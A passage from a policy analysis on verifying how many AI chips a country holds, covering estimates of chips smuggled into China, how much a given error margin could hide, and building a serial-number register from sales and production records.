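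The documented cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90 percent of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations. If NVIDIA is right that it later found almost all of Megaspeed's missing chips, the total falls to about 171,000.

Nanos and colleagues suggest a higher figure. They consistently find more GPUs leaving factories than they can locate in data centers outside China, and conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts each, that would be about a million H100s. Their method is close to a national balance, but some of the GPUs they couldn't locate could be in servers waiting for installation or in data centers they missed.

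With ranges this wide, outsiders could not tell whether China's declaration was complete. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Adding the range for smuggled chips gives a total of 1.5 to 2.8 million. If the true total were 1.9 million, China could hide 400,000 and declare 1.5 million, which would still be within the range.

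### What a 5 percent error could hide

An estimate accurate to 5 percent would be much better than these, but in a country with 5 million chips, 250,000 undeclared ones could still go undetected. The table shows how long the hidden chips would need to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, if they were H100s running at 40 percent utilization.

| Error in a total of 5 million | Chips it could hide | Time to finish the run |
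|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250,000 | 28 hours |
| 1% | 50,000 | 6 days |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 58 days |
| 0.02% | 1,000 | 290 days |

Counting chips at a site is far more precise than reconciling national totals. A 5 percent error in the national total is 250,000 chips, while 300 random checks at a 100,000-chip site can reliably detect a loss of 1,000. Checking more chips at declared sites would not reduce the national error, because it comes from the production and trade figures.

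China would also worry about the same margin of error in the United States' count. If the United States held 72 percent of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a 5 percent error would be almost 800,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled into China.

Estimating chips from revenue therefore has the same weakness as plutonium accounting, in which a diversion can go undetected if it is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. A national balance can be precise enough only if it uses serial numbers. Inspectors would start with every number the chip makers had issued and remove those of exported, destroyed and declared chips. The remaining numbers would identify the specific chips to look for.

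### Building the first register from sales records

Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips through supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence. Supply-chain tracking would naturally start with the manufacturers' sales records. NVIDIA could provide each chip's serial number and first buyer, and server makers and distributors would then add their own customers. Owners would declare the chips they had, and the registry would compare those declarations with the sales records. If a chip appeared in the sales records but in no declaration, investigators would visit its last known buyer.

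Gaps in sales records compound with each sale. If a chip typically changes hands three times and companies can document 95 percent of the sales at each step, inspectors can use the records to trace about 86 percent of chips to their current owners. In a country with 5 million chips, that leaves about 700,000 to find by other means. Most of their owners would probably declare them, but inspectors could not confirm from the sales records that everyone had.

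Some sales records give only quantities. If an invoice lists 400 GPUs without serial numbers, the buyer could declare any 400 of the same model, including chips diverted from somewhere else. The server maker may be able to trace the chips it sold, as Gigabyte reportedly did with the Shanghai rack. Otherwise, inspectors would have to read the serial numbers at the buyer's site and check that nobody else had claimed them.

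Old chips are harder to trace because they may have had several owners, some of which no longer exist. Epoch AI's NVIDIA estimates start only in 2022, so they miss the first A100s. These gaps matter little for a country's total computing power, since recent chips account for most of it, but they matter more under a threshold as low as 16 H100s, which someone could reach with cheap second-hand chips. These chips may be missing from the records because their owners thought they weren't worth recording, as happened with South Africa's depleted uranium.

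Foreign sales records are little help in counting chips made in China. Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for Huawei's output and mainly on the annual report for Cambricon, another Chinese chip maker. Some of the silicon in these chips came from abroad. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced more than three million advanced dies (individual pieces of silicon) for Chinese companies, and Huawei stockpiled dies and memory before export controls took effect. Some chips contain two dies, so three million dies could become 1.5 to 3 million chips, minus any defective ones.

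Inspectors could test China's declared production as they tested South Africa's. Suppose a factory processed 20,000 wafers with room for 60 dies each, and reported that half the dies, or 600,000, worked. If the true share was 60 percent, it made 720,000 good dies and could have hidden 120,000 by recording them as defective. Inspectors would want to see the factory's test records and count the rejected dies before anyone destroyed them. They could also check purchases of high-bandwidth memory, because each chip of a given model needs a fixed amount.

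China would also have a reason to leave smuggled chips out of its declaration. Their serial numbers would lead American investigators to the original buyers, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would give the US government the full register. Inspectors reached a conclusion about South Africa's uranium even though it kept some of its suppliers secret, but serial numbers make chip suppliers much harder to hide. The two governments could agree not to prosecute anyone over chips that appeared in the first declaration. The United States would give up some smuggling prosecutions, but inspectors would learn where hundreds of thousands of chips were.
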